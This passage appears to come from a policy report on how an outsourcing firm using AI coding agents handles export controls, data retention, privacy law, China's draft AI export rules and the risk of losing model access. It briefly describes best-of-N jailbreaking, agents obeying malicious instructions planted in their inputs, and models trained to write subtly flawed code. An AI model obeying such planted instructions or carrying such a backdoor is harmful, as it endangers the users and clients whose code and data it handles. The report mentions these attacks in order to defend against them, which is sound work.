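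Escorts don't solve the export problem either, because supervising someone's actions doesn't stop that person from learning what is on the screen. If an American at Aldermark typed commands for the Polish engineer in Kraków and read the furnace cooling rate aloud, the engineer would still receive controlled technology.

Coding agents create the same skill gap. A junior engineer who approves an agent's changes in an unfamiliar programming language is in much the same position as the $18-an-hour escort. A second model can help by explaining what the code does, but the engineer may not be able to tell when the explanation is wrong.

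Aldermark would need supervisors who could have written each change themselves. They should test each change on a copy of the system first, and have the authority to refuse it without being blamed for the delay. This supervision is expensive. If the 90 workers in Pune each made three changes a day and each review took 15 minutes, Aldermark would need nine full-time reviewers. If only the ten engineers who work on the test rigs needed this supervision, one reviewer could do it.

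## Protecting client data and workers' personal data

A Norvane developer in Manila is trying to find out why Aldermark's latest payroll run failed. The error log includes the name, salary and bank account number of a machinist in Ohio. The developer has permission to read the log, so the access limits don't stop them from pasting it into the model and asking what went wrong. Sending a bank account number abroad doesn't require an export licence, but pasting the log discloses the machinist's details to companies that Aldermark may never have dealt with.

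### The path of one payroll record

Suppose Norvane holds the account and buys the model directly from its provider. The record can then reach six places.

| Where the record goes | Who is responsible | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's laptop | Norvane | The security terms of Aldermark's outsourcing contract |
| Norvane's tenant (its own area of the provider's service), which holds saved chats | Norvane, whose administrators choose the settings | The data processing agreement between Aldermark and Norvane |
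| The servers that run the model | The provider | The provider's commercial terms and its data processing agreement with Norvane |
| The provider's safety logs | The provider | Its retention terms |
| A reviewer's screen, if software flags the chat | The provider | Its terms on who may read stored prompts |
| Training data, if Norvane has allowed that | Norvane for allowing it, the provider for how it uses the data | The provider's no-training clause |

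A data processing agreement limits what a company may do with personal data it handles for someone else. Aldermark has one with Norvane, and Norvane has one with the provider, but Aldermark has no contract with the provider. If the provider mishandles the record, Aldermark will usually have to pursue Norvane. Norvane therefore shouldn't promise Aldermark anything the provider's terms contradict. If Norvane has agreed to delete client data within seven days, it can't send that data to a model whose provider keeps prompts for 30 days.

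Buying a model through a reseller changes which companies handle the data. When a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic processes the prompts while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to a question-and-answer post on Microsoft Learn. For OpenAI's models in Foundry, Microsoft runs the models itself and says that OpenAI can't see the data. A developer who picks a different model from the same Foundry menu may therefore be sending data to a different company.

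A developer can also bypass all these agreements by using a personal account. If a consumer lets Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude, Anthropic may keep those chats in its training systems for up to five years with identifying details removed. Norvane's no-training clause wouldn't cover chats from a personal account, so Norvane should block personal AI accounts on work laptops.

### Zero retention, residency and no-training promises

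Zero data retention (ZDR) means that the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request, with some exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

ZDR also doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and outside tools connected to a model have their own retention rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features a customer must switch off or avoid. For example, if the model looks something up in Google Maps, Google stores the prompt for 30 days, and the customer can't turn that off. A provider's ZDR also doesn't apply to the chats and logs that Norvane keeps.

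Data residency determines the region where the provider stores data, and sometimes the region where it runs the model. OpenAI offers storage in India and Canada but regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A client that chooses Indian storage may therefore have its prompts processed in another country. OpenAI's residency promise does not cover account details or usage statistics.

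Data residency doesn't control where people read the data, either. OpenAI's terms exclude transfers that result from the user's location. If Aldermark stores a payroll file in Frankfurt and a developer in Manila opens it, the contents reach the Philippines even though the stored copy stays in Germany. Microsoft addresses part of this problem for its own staff. When a customer deploys OpenAI's models in the European Economic Area (EEA), the Microsoft employees who review flagged prompts are also in the EEA.

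A no-training promise means the provider won't use the data to improve its models without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make this promise to business customers. It doesn't stop them from storing prompts or having staff read them. The account holder gives the permission, so Norvane could opt in to training on Aldermark's data unless their contract forbids it. The contract should also prohibit Norvane from using Aldermark's prompts to build its own products, since the provider's promise covers only the provider.

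It is safer not to send the machinist's details at all. The developer needs to know that an account number is missing a digit, not whose number it is. Norvane could run a script that replaces names and numbers with invented ones before the log reaches the model. The script would miss some details, but it would help regardless of the provider's terms.

### The 30-day rule for Fable

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. Business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) for other Claude models couldn't use it for Fable or Mythos.

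Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each prompt without storing it can't detect the pattern. Stolen logins, a particular concern for a contractor firm with 50,000 logins, are also hard to detect this way because each request from the thief may look like ordinary work.

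Many customers accepted this reasoning but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they had to notify their own customers and change contracts to add a company that stores sensitive data. Some also had rules about who could see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read stored conversations, and records each access in a log they can't alter. These are good protections against a nosy employee, but a bank's rules may still bar an Anthropic reviewer from reading the file.

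Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic had acknowledged that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

There is a strong case for keeping some data, but a weaker one for keeping it exactly 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing why it had to be a month. A patient attacker could spread requests over a longer period. The stored data also becomes worth stealing. If each of the 200 people on the Aldermark project sent 40 prompts every working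 day, the store would hold about 168,000 of their prompts at any time, along with the answers.

In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across stored prompts that OpenAI's staff can't read. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The customer still has to keep the data for 30 days, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data periodically and alerts the customer to anything suspicious. Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert, but not the conversations that triggered it.

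According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), EFS stores those records in a protected format that even the customer's own staff can't open directly. The alerts contain no prompts or answers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026), so an investigator needs separate logs. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents.

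EFS works well for a bank that runs its own account but does less for an outsourcer's client. If Norvane is the customer, Aldermark's data moves from Anthropic's storage to Norvane's, and an alert about a dishonest Norvane worker goes to Norvane. Aldermark's contract should require Norvane to pass on such alerts within a day, because Norvane may prefer to deal with them quietly.

### Retention terms in late 2026

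The terms depend on the model and on who sells it. Google Cloud, for instance, applies different rules to its own Gemini models than to the Claude and OpenAI models it resells. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock lets the customer choose a retention setting and blocks requests to any model that requires more retention than that setting allows.

| Service | What it keeps for safety checks by default | How a customer can avoid this |
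|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | EFS, or temporary ZDR on Fable for eligible customers |
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | ZDR with OpenAI's approval, which it can withdraw for particular models |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, and newer GPT models, on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | ZDR for some models, if the model's provider approves |
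| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts linked to suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement, which exempts the customer by default |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | A sample of prompts and answers where software suspects abuse | Microsoft's approval to switch off storage and human review |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary ZDR option to customers' "own internal business applications", which may exclude work that outsourcers do for clients. Norvane's own payroll would qualify, but Aldermark's might not, so Norvane should get Anthropic's answer in writing.

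Anthropic and Google also describe the handling of stored Fable data differently. Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud when a customer uses the model there. Google says the customer must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements would be true if Anthropic's software examined the data inside Google's cloud, but a client that objects to Anthropic seeing its data should ask about this first.

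Norvane can use different retention settings for different work. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how an organisation with ZDR can turn on storage for one workspace. Norvane could use Fable in that workspace for code that contains no personal data, and keep payroll in another workspace with an older model and ZDR.

### The Justice Department's data security programme

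Since April 2025, the US rule 28 CFR Part 202 has restricted deals that give certain foreign parties access to Americans' sensitive data. Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb list the countries of concern as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons" linked to those countries.

According to the Department of Justice, the rule covers vendor and employment agreements as well as investment deals and the sale of data. Aldermark's contract with Norvane is a vendor agreement. Hiring a freelancer wouldn't avoid the rule, because paying an independent contractor for a service is also a vendor agreement. eCFR's *§ 202.217 Employment agreement* excludes independent contractors only from the definition of an employment agreement.

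Except for government-related data, the rule applies only to bulk data, which means data on more than 10,000 Americans for financial or health data and more than 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as face templates. If Aldermark has 4,000 American employees, their bank details alone fall below the financial threshold. But if its factory time clocks recognise faces, the employees' face templates are well above the biometric threshold. Encrypting the data or removing names doesn't take it outside the rule, as Corporate Compliance Insights notes.

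A foreign individual is a covered person if they live mainly in a country of concern, or if they work for its government or a covered company. Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person, so the Chinese citizen in Toronto isn't one. The Kraków developer probably wouldn't be either, even if the relative's flat were in China, because the visits last only a few weeks a year.

A company is covered if it is based in a country of concern or covered owners hold at least half of it. Norvane isn't covered now, but it would be if a Chinese group bought 60% of its shares. Aldermark could then let it handle the face templates only under federal security requirements, which aim to keep covered persons from seeing the data in usable form. Greenberg Traurig adds that companies must investigate such deals, keep records and carry out annual audits. The rule exempts some payroll and personnel work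 within a single corporate group, but Aldermark and Norvane aren't in the same group.

Subcontracting is harder. Suppose Norvane, still Indian-owned, hired a firm in Shenzhen to maintain the time clocks without telling Aldermark. Aldermark's contract would be with a company that isn't covered, but a covered person would have the templates. Aldermark would have a reasonable defence if it didn't know, but the rule prohibits evasion and knowingly directing a forbidden deal. Aldermark should ban such subcontracting in the contract and check who logs in.

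### Transfers under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A company can send data fairly freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. For other countries, it usually needs standard contractual clauses written by the Commission, and must assess whether local law would undermine them.

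The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats remote access by a separate company outside the EEA as a transfer. If Aldermark has a sales office in Germany and stores the payroll of its 60 employees there in Frankfurt, a transfer takes place whenever Norvane's staff in Pune or Manila open a record. Neither India nor the Philippines has an adequacy decision, so the companies need the clauses and the assessment. Canada has an adequacy decision for commercial organisations, which makes access from Toronto simpler. Access by Norvane's Polish company in Kraków is not a transfer outside the EEA, because Poland is in the EU.

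The developer who works from a relative's flat resembles an example in the Board's guidelines, in which an employee opens company files during a business trip. Under the guidelines, the employee's access isn't a transfer, because the employee is part of the company and not a separate recipient. Norvane still has to protect the data.

The GDPR can also protect the machinist in Ohio, because it applies to personal data handled by a company's European office even if the people it describes live elsewhere. If the Kraków office forwards the machinist's record to Norvane's parent company in Pune, that is also a transfer under the GDPR.

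### The proposed GSA clause

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, proposed a contract clause, 552.239-7001, on government data in language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) dates the revised draft to 17 June. The clause was still a draft when PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, sent its comments on 3 August, so the wording may change.

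The clause would apply when a language model processes government data under a contract. PubKGroup reports exceptions for models embedded in commercial products and for incidental use. Contractors would have to restrict access to the data, keep it out of model training, report incidents within 72 hours and deal with risks from foreign control.

According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), these duties would pass down the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that have no contract with the government. PSC objected that this was unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may not know who is running its model, so it is hard to see how it could accept a duty about a particular agency's data.

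Suppose Aldermark sells spare parts to federal agencies through a GSA contract, and a Norvane engineer in Pune gives a coding agent a file of real orders so that it can find out why some went missing. Aldermark would need to pass the relevant duties to Norvane, which would probably count as a service provider or integrator, and make sure the model's provider had accepted its share. PSC welcomed the revised draft's move towards judging foreign ownership by risk, which should help an Indian company.

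A long chain of suppliers could make the 72-hour deadline hard to meet. If the staffing agency in Manila took two days to tell Norvane about a stolen laptop and Norvane took another day to tell Aldermark, Aldermark might already be late, depending on when the 72 hours began. A 12-hour limit for each supplier would leave Aldermark at least two days to investigate and report. The forgotten military folder is a separate matter, because a contract directly with the Pentagon normally has its own security clauses.

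### Identity checks and monitoring of workers

Norvane holds sensitive data about its own workers as well. The identity checks produce passport scans and face images, and the security system records which files people open and what they ask the model. Some employers also record workers' screens.

Norvane decides why it collects this data, so it has the main legal responsibility for it. Aldermark may reasonably ask whether Norvane has checked an engineer's identity, but it doesn't need a copy of the passport.

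The legal limits vary between Norvane's offices. The GDPR gives special protection to face templates that identify a person, and European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as sufficient, because employees find it hard to refuse an employer. Poland's Labour Code allows biometric checks where an employer needs them to control access to especially important information. That supports face checks for the turbine-blade workspace, but not for everyone who uses a model to write emails. Polish employers must also give staff at least two weeks' notice before monitoring work email or similar activity.

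Ontario requires employers with 25 or more workers to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but doesn't limit the monitoring through this requirement. The Philippines requires employers to declare a purpose for collecting data and to collect it in proportion to that purpose. India's 2023 data protection law is more permissive, since it lets employers use staff data without consent to prevent corporate espionage or protect trade secrets. Norvane would find it easier to apply the stricter European standard everywhere than to run four systems, though it would give up some monitoring in Pune that Indian law allows.

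Whether an employer told workers about monitoring can affect how a court rules. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had warned him how far the monitoring would go. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions, even if they've been told about it, except for medical or safety reasons. Norvane can therefore compare an engineer's face with a hiring photo in Kraków, but it can't use the webcam to look for signs of guilt.

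Screen recording can also expose the client data it is meant to protect. If Norvane took a screenshot every five minutes from each of the 200 Aldermark workers, it would collect 19,200 images in an eight-hour day. Some would show bank details that the developer had removed before using the model, and others could show export-controlled drawings. An investigator would usually learn more from a record of which repository the worker opened and which commands the agent ran. Norvane could limit screenshots to the most sensitive workspace and delete them after a few days.

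Monitoring data can cross borders as well. If the Kraków office sends activity logs to its parent company in Pune, that is an international transfer under the GDPR, even though both belong to the same group. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data, including some identity documents, to the United States without adequate safeguards. Uber said it would appeal.

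### When a contractor firm is breached

The Mercor hackers allegedly took job applicants' profiles and other personal information. A thief with a Norvane worker's passport scan and face image could apply for remote jobs in that worker's name. If the thief also used them to verify an OpenAI account, the worker might be unable to verify their own.

For workers with the most sensitive access, a screening file may do more harm than a passport if leaked. The file could list an engineer's relatives abroad, regular trips and former employers. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find someone who has access to Aldermark's blade settings and whose parent it could threaten.

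Norvane must keep the screening files of workers it clears under the export exception for foreign employees. For most of the roughly 49,800 people outside the Aldermark project, it could keep the date and result of the identity check and delete the passport scan, unless local law required a copy. Norvane would then have to repeat the check if a dispute arose, but that is a small burden compared with a leak of tens of thousands of passport scans.

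After a breach, Norvane generally has 72 hours under the GDPR to tell the regulator, and it must also tell the workers if the risk to them is high. The Philippines has a 72-hour rule for serious breaches too. Norvane should pay for replacement documents and warn its providers so they can watch for new accounts in those workers' names. It should ask the Manila staffing agency to do the same, because the agency has its own copies of about 17 of the passports.

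## Other countries' export rules and the risk of losing access

Norvane's offices also have to follow the export laws of the countries they are in. Suppose BIS licenses Aldermark to send the turbine-blade settings to Kraków, and an engineer there wants to forward them to Pune. Norvane would need permission from BIS for the reexport and from the Polish authorities for an export from the European Union. If the Pune office then sent the settings to Manila, India could require a licence too.

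One file can need several licences because the United States, Britain, India and almost every EU country belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use technology. The blade technology is on all their lists in much the same words. China isn't a member, and in October 2026 it proposed its own controls on frontier models.

### European, British and Indian rules

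The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers software and technology as well as goods. Emailing listed technology to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. If the Kraków office puts the blade settings in a folder that Pune can open, it may have exported them even if no one in Pune opens it. BIS is more lenient because it doesn't treat potential access as a release.

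The EU is more lenient than the US on nationality. It has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Chinese citizen working in Kraków could read the settings there without an EU licence, although US law would treat this as a deemed reexport to China. British law similarly controls electronic transfers of listed software and technology to people abroad, but a colleague's nationality ordinarily makes no difference inside the UK. Both the EU and the UK can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it is meant for certain weapons or military uses.

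India's export control list, SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies), has a category that follows the Wassenaar dual-use list, including software and technology. The trade statute behind it is unusually broad because it counts supplying a service from India to another country as an export. India could therefore restrict a hosted model without arguing, as the US government did in June, that the user receives the model. But it would first have to specify the service, and SCOMET has no entry written for frontier models.

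The EU and British lists have no such entry either. The closest entry covers software "specially designed" to create, control or deliver programs that break into computers. A model that also does ordinary programming is hard to describe that way, even if it is very good at hacking.

An ordinary seat therefore probably needs no export licence from the EU, Britain or India, but what a worker types into the model may need one. An engineer in Pune who pastes SCOMET-listed technology into a chat window sends it from India to the provider's servers in the United States, and Indian rules apply to that transfer regardless of the model's status under American law.

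### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. In recent years the ministries had mostly used the catalogue for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

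The draft would require a licence to export the core technologies of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

- The developer trained the model with at least 10^26 computing operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights).
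- The model ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

No released Chinese model met the first test when ChinaTalk checked in October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and more will follow, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third test is the vaguest. It can cover rankings for usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. A fairly weak model could therefore need a licence because many people use it.

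The ministries also propose banning exports of models trained on China's "core data" and requiring a licence for those trained on "important data". The country's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger security, the economy or public safety. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) notes an exception where important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions.

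The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the data test and the size test as a single requirement. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which both cover the draft's entries in more detail, treat them as separate. A firm should therefore assume that a model of 2 trillion parameters is covered even if its developer used no sensitive data.

China's commerce ministry has addressed a question that Lutnick's June letter left open, whether providing access to a model is an export. In its published answers on the draft, the ministry says the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, and that they don't cover customers who only use a model remotely.

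| How Norvane might get a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As weights that the developer is about to publish | Automatic licence available |
| As private weights for Norvane's own servers outside China | Licence needed |
| On the developer's own cloud outside China | Within the controls, but an automatic licence may be available |
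| As a lightweight version on a laptop or phone | Outside the controls, though the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" in detail |

Chinese law restricts API access the least, but an API can be the worst option for Aldermark's data. If the API runs on servers in China, every prompt would go there, and a prompt containing the blade settings would be an export to a country under a US arms embargo. Running the weights in Pune keeps the prompts out of China, but the developer may need a licence for that.

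### The registration duty and the state of the draft

Part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Anyone exporting a listed technology from China must now register first, even if the export began before that date. This applies to selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its Chinese owner to a foreign company. The exporter must state the recipient, destination, technology, use and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

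Registration hasn't stopped releases so far. According to a state broadcaster's social media account, summarised in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed technology abroad within a week. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but anyone could easily check the two companies' releases.

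Comments closed on 15 November, and in early December law firms were still describing the catalogue changes as a proposal. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, Yulchon expected the ministries to settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described the changes as a draft in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December.

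The ministries published the draft of the previous revision on 2 January 2025 and the final version on 15 July, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) recorded. If the ministries move at the same pace, the AI controls would become final around late April 2027. Until then, exporters have to keep registering.

### Contractor firms that use or fine-tune Chinese models

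If Norvane has already downloaded a public Chinese model, the draft wouldn't make it delete the weights or stop using them, but access to the next version is uncertain. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, saw this uncertainty as the main problem for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen models, since the final rules could affect future releases and commercial use. A firm that depends on a model's updates could be left with an outdated copy.

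Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, for instance to teach it a client's programming conventions. If Norvane does this in Pune with public weights, no restricted technology leaves China. But if its subcontractor in Shenzhen does the work and sends the result to Pune, technology leaves China, and the new weights aren't public even though the original ones were. If the base model has more than 2 trillion parameters, the subcontractor should assume it has to register now and may need a licence later.

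Sharing code between offices of one company could also count as an export. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities exporters must register. The simplest precaution is for Norvane to do its fine-tuning outside China.

### A clash between China and the European Union

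A company can sometimes obey two export regimes by following the stricter one, but not when one government demands information and another objects to the demand.

In August 2026 China's Ministry of Justice ruled that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by making cross-border inquiries of Chinese entities in its investigation of JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, according to a weekly legal bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. EU officials had made the inquiries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets them examine foreign state support for companies doing business in Europe. A company facing such inquiries risks trouble with EU authorities if it withholds its records and with Chinese authorities if it hands them over.

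The case did not involve AI, but the November chip rule may likewise require a data centre to ask who owns its customers. If a Chinese group owned part of Norvane and the Chinese authorities objected to such inquiries, Norvane might be unable to answer fully. The data centre would then probably refuse to serve Norvane, even if a full answer would have been acceptable.

### Losing access by government order

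Security covers availability as well as secrecy, so a bank has a security problem if its outsourcer can't fix the payment system, even if nobody has stolen any data.

During an outage, the provider is trying to restore the service and can usually estimate when it will succeed. After the June order to withdraw its models, Anthropic had no way of knowing when it could switch them back on. Buying Claude through Amazon or Google instead would not have helped. A withdrawal order can also apply to only some workers, so that some members of a team lose a tool their colleagues still have.

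President Macron raised this risk at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next", it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

The immediate disruption to Indian outsourcers was probably small. The two models were only three days old, so few firms could have built much on them, and older Claude models still worked. An order against a model that 50,000 people had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

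The large firms haven't abandoned Claude since then, as Cognizant's new managed service shows. But HCLTech has also invested in Sarvam, an Indian AI model developer subject to Indian law, though Sarvam's models may not be as good as Anthropic's.

Suppliers outside the United States and China are hard to find. National Law Review reported in July that the two countries control roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that France's Mistral is the only company elsewhere consistently described as near the frontier. Many national projects also build on another developer's model. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Alibaba's Qwen, so they may carry some of its legal risks.

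### The argument over driving customers away

Critics of broad US controls argue that the controls push customers towards Chinese models, which costs American companies revenue and reduces Washington's influence over how people use AI. On this view, one sudden shutdown can do lasting damage, because a customer who has spent months moving to another supplier has little reason to come back.

By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, according to National Law Review. That share is weak evidence about why a bank or an outsourcer would change supplier, because it had been growing for well over a year before the June order and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price.

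Some American companies want access to the Chinese models. In *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms*, Tang (2026) reported that the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, had urged Washington not to block them. Tang, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, argued that a block would strengthen the largest US providers and keep their prices high. Whatever the newspaper's motives, the start-ups do have an interest in cheap models.

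Supporters of export controls reply that keeping some abilities out of hostile hands justifies the lost sales. If a model can find serious flaws in power grids or banks faster than their owners can repair them, delaying hostile access by even a few months gives the owners more time. The Chinese government evidently accepts a version of this argument. Its draft export rules would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

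The effect of an export control depends largely on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. US government evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, and in July judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A control on an ability that only American models have could therefore work for roughly half a year, but it would have no effect if customers could immediately download a Chinese model with the same ability.

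That supports narrow limits on models' exceptional abilities, with enough warning for customers to prepare. It doesn't support cutting off Norvane's payroll team, since Chinese models can fix payroll software too.

### Using several providers

Having a second provider protects well against an outage or a contract dispute at one company. It protects less well against US government restrictions, because the government has authority over both Anthropic and OpenAI and got both to restrict models in June.

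Suppose, hypothetically, that each of two providers has a 4% chance of a long interruption in any year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. If a quarter of each provider's risk comes from government action that would hit both at once, the chance rises to about 1.1%, almost seven times as high.

| Norvane's fallback | Outage at one provider | Order against one US model | Order against all US frontier models |
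|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | Usually fails too | Worked in June | Depends on the order |
| A second US provider | Works | Works unless its models are restricted too | Fails |
| Open weights on Norvane's own servers | Works | Works | Works |

If a spare seat cost $20 a month, 50,000 of them would cost $12 million a year. Spares for the 200 people on the Aldermark project would cost $48,000, which is much easier to justify. A second provider would also handle client data, so Aldermark has to approve it in advance, because renegotiating a data processing agreement takes time.

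### Models that can be swapped

A second contract is of little use if Norvane's tools work with only one model. Many companies put a gateway between their software and the providers, so that an administrator can redirect requests without rewriting every program. The gateway can also apply the same access limits and logging to each model. But it holds the keys to all the models, so an attacker who breaks into it can steal every key.

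Even with a gateway, models aren't interchangeable. One may ignore an instruction that another follows, or handle long files less well. An agent that asks before deleting anything under one provider's settings may not ask under another's. Norvane should keep a set of real tasks with known answers and run them on the backup model whenever the main or backup model changes.

Firms that want this flexibility have to give up some of each provider's special features. For Aldermark's test rigs, where a wrong reading could ground an aircraft part, letting work stop for a few days may be better than switching to a model nobody has tested on the rigs' code.

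### Open weights run locally

Once Norvane has downloaded a model's weights, no provider can switch them off, so downloading is the best protection against a sudden order. Norvane can also keep all its prompts on its own servers.

Norvane would need a lot of hardware to run a model itself. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills about 2,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes, so a single copy nearly fills it, and thousands of workers would need many copies. A smaller model is cheaper and may be good enough for routine code. Norvane would also have to install security fixes and watch for misuse, because no provider would do either.

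Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and National Law Review warns that US companies can violate export rules by using them. Running public weights on a US server sends nothing to China, but a company might break the rules if it sends the developer a failed task containing controlled code so that the developer can fix a bug. Clients with US government contracts may be barred from using Chinese models at all, and the start-ups' letter suggests that companies take the possibility of a wider US ban seriously.

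The security questions are harder to settle. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code in certain situations, and nobody can rule that out by reading the weights. A model can also be a security risk without any malice from its developer. In 2025, US government testers found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. Newer models may do better, but Norvane should test for this before letting one read Aldermark's repositories. It should also block the model's server from the internet and keep the agent's permissions as narrow as it would for Claude.

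Updates to these models can also stop. In July, before the Chinese draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) advised companies that depend on Chinese open models to keep a backup provider, because future versions might be released without downloadable weights.

### Contract terms and rehearsals

A contract can set out what happens after a suspension, though it can't oblige a provider to break the law. Norvane could ask for immediate notice where the law allows it, access to an older model, a refund for the lost days and a way to retrieve its saved work. A customer with 50,000 seats has some chance of getting these terms, but a 20-person subcontractor has very little.

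Norvane's contract with Aldermark needs a matching clause. If Norvane promised to repair faults within four hours because its engineers had a coding agent, it could owe Aldermark penalties for repairs delayed by a shutdown that neither company caused. The contract could extend the deadlines during a suspension and list the jobs that engineers must always be able to do without the agent.

They should then rehearse the plan. Having ten engineers work on the backup model for one day every three months would take 320 hours a year. The exercise should include switching off the main model while an agent is halfway through changing a database, since someone has to know which steps the agent completed and how to undo them. They should also check what the workers do during the outage, because an engineer with a deadline and no approved model may well paste the client's code into a personal AI account.
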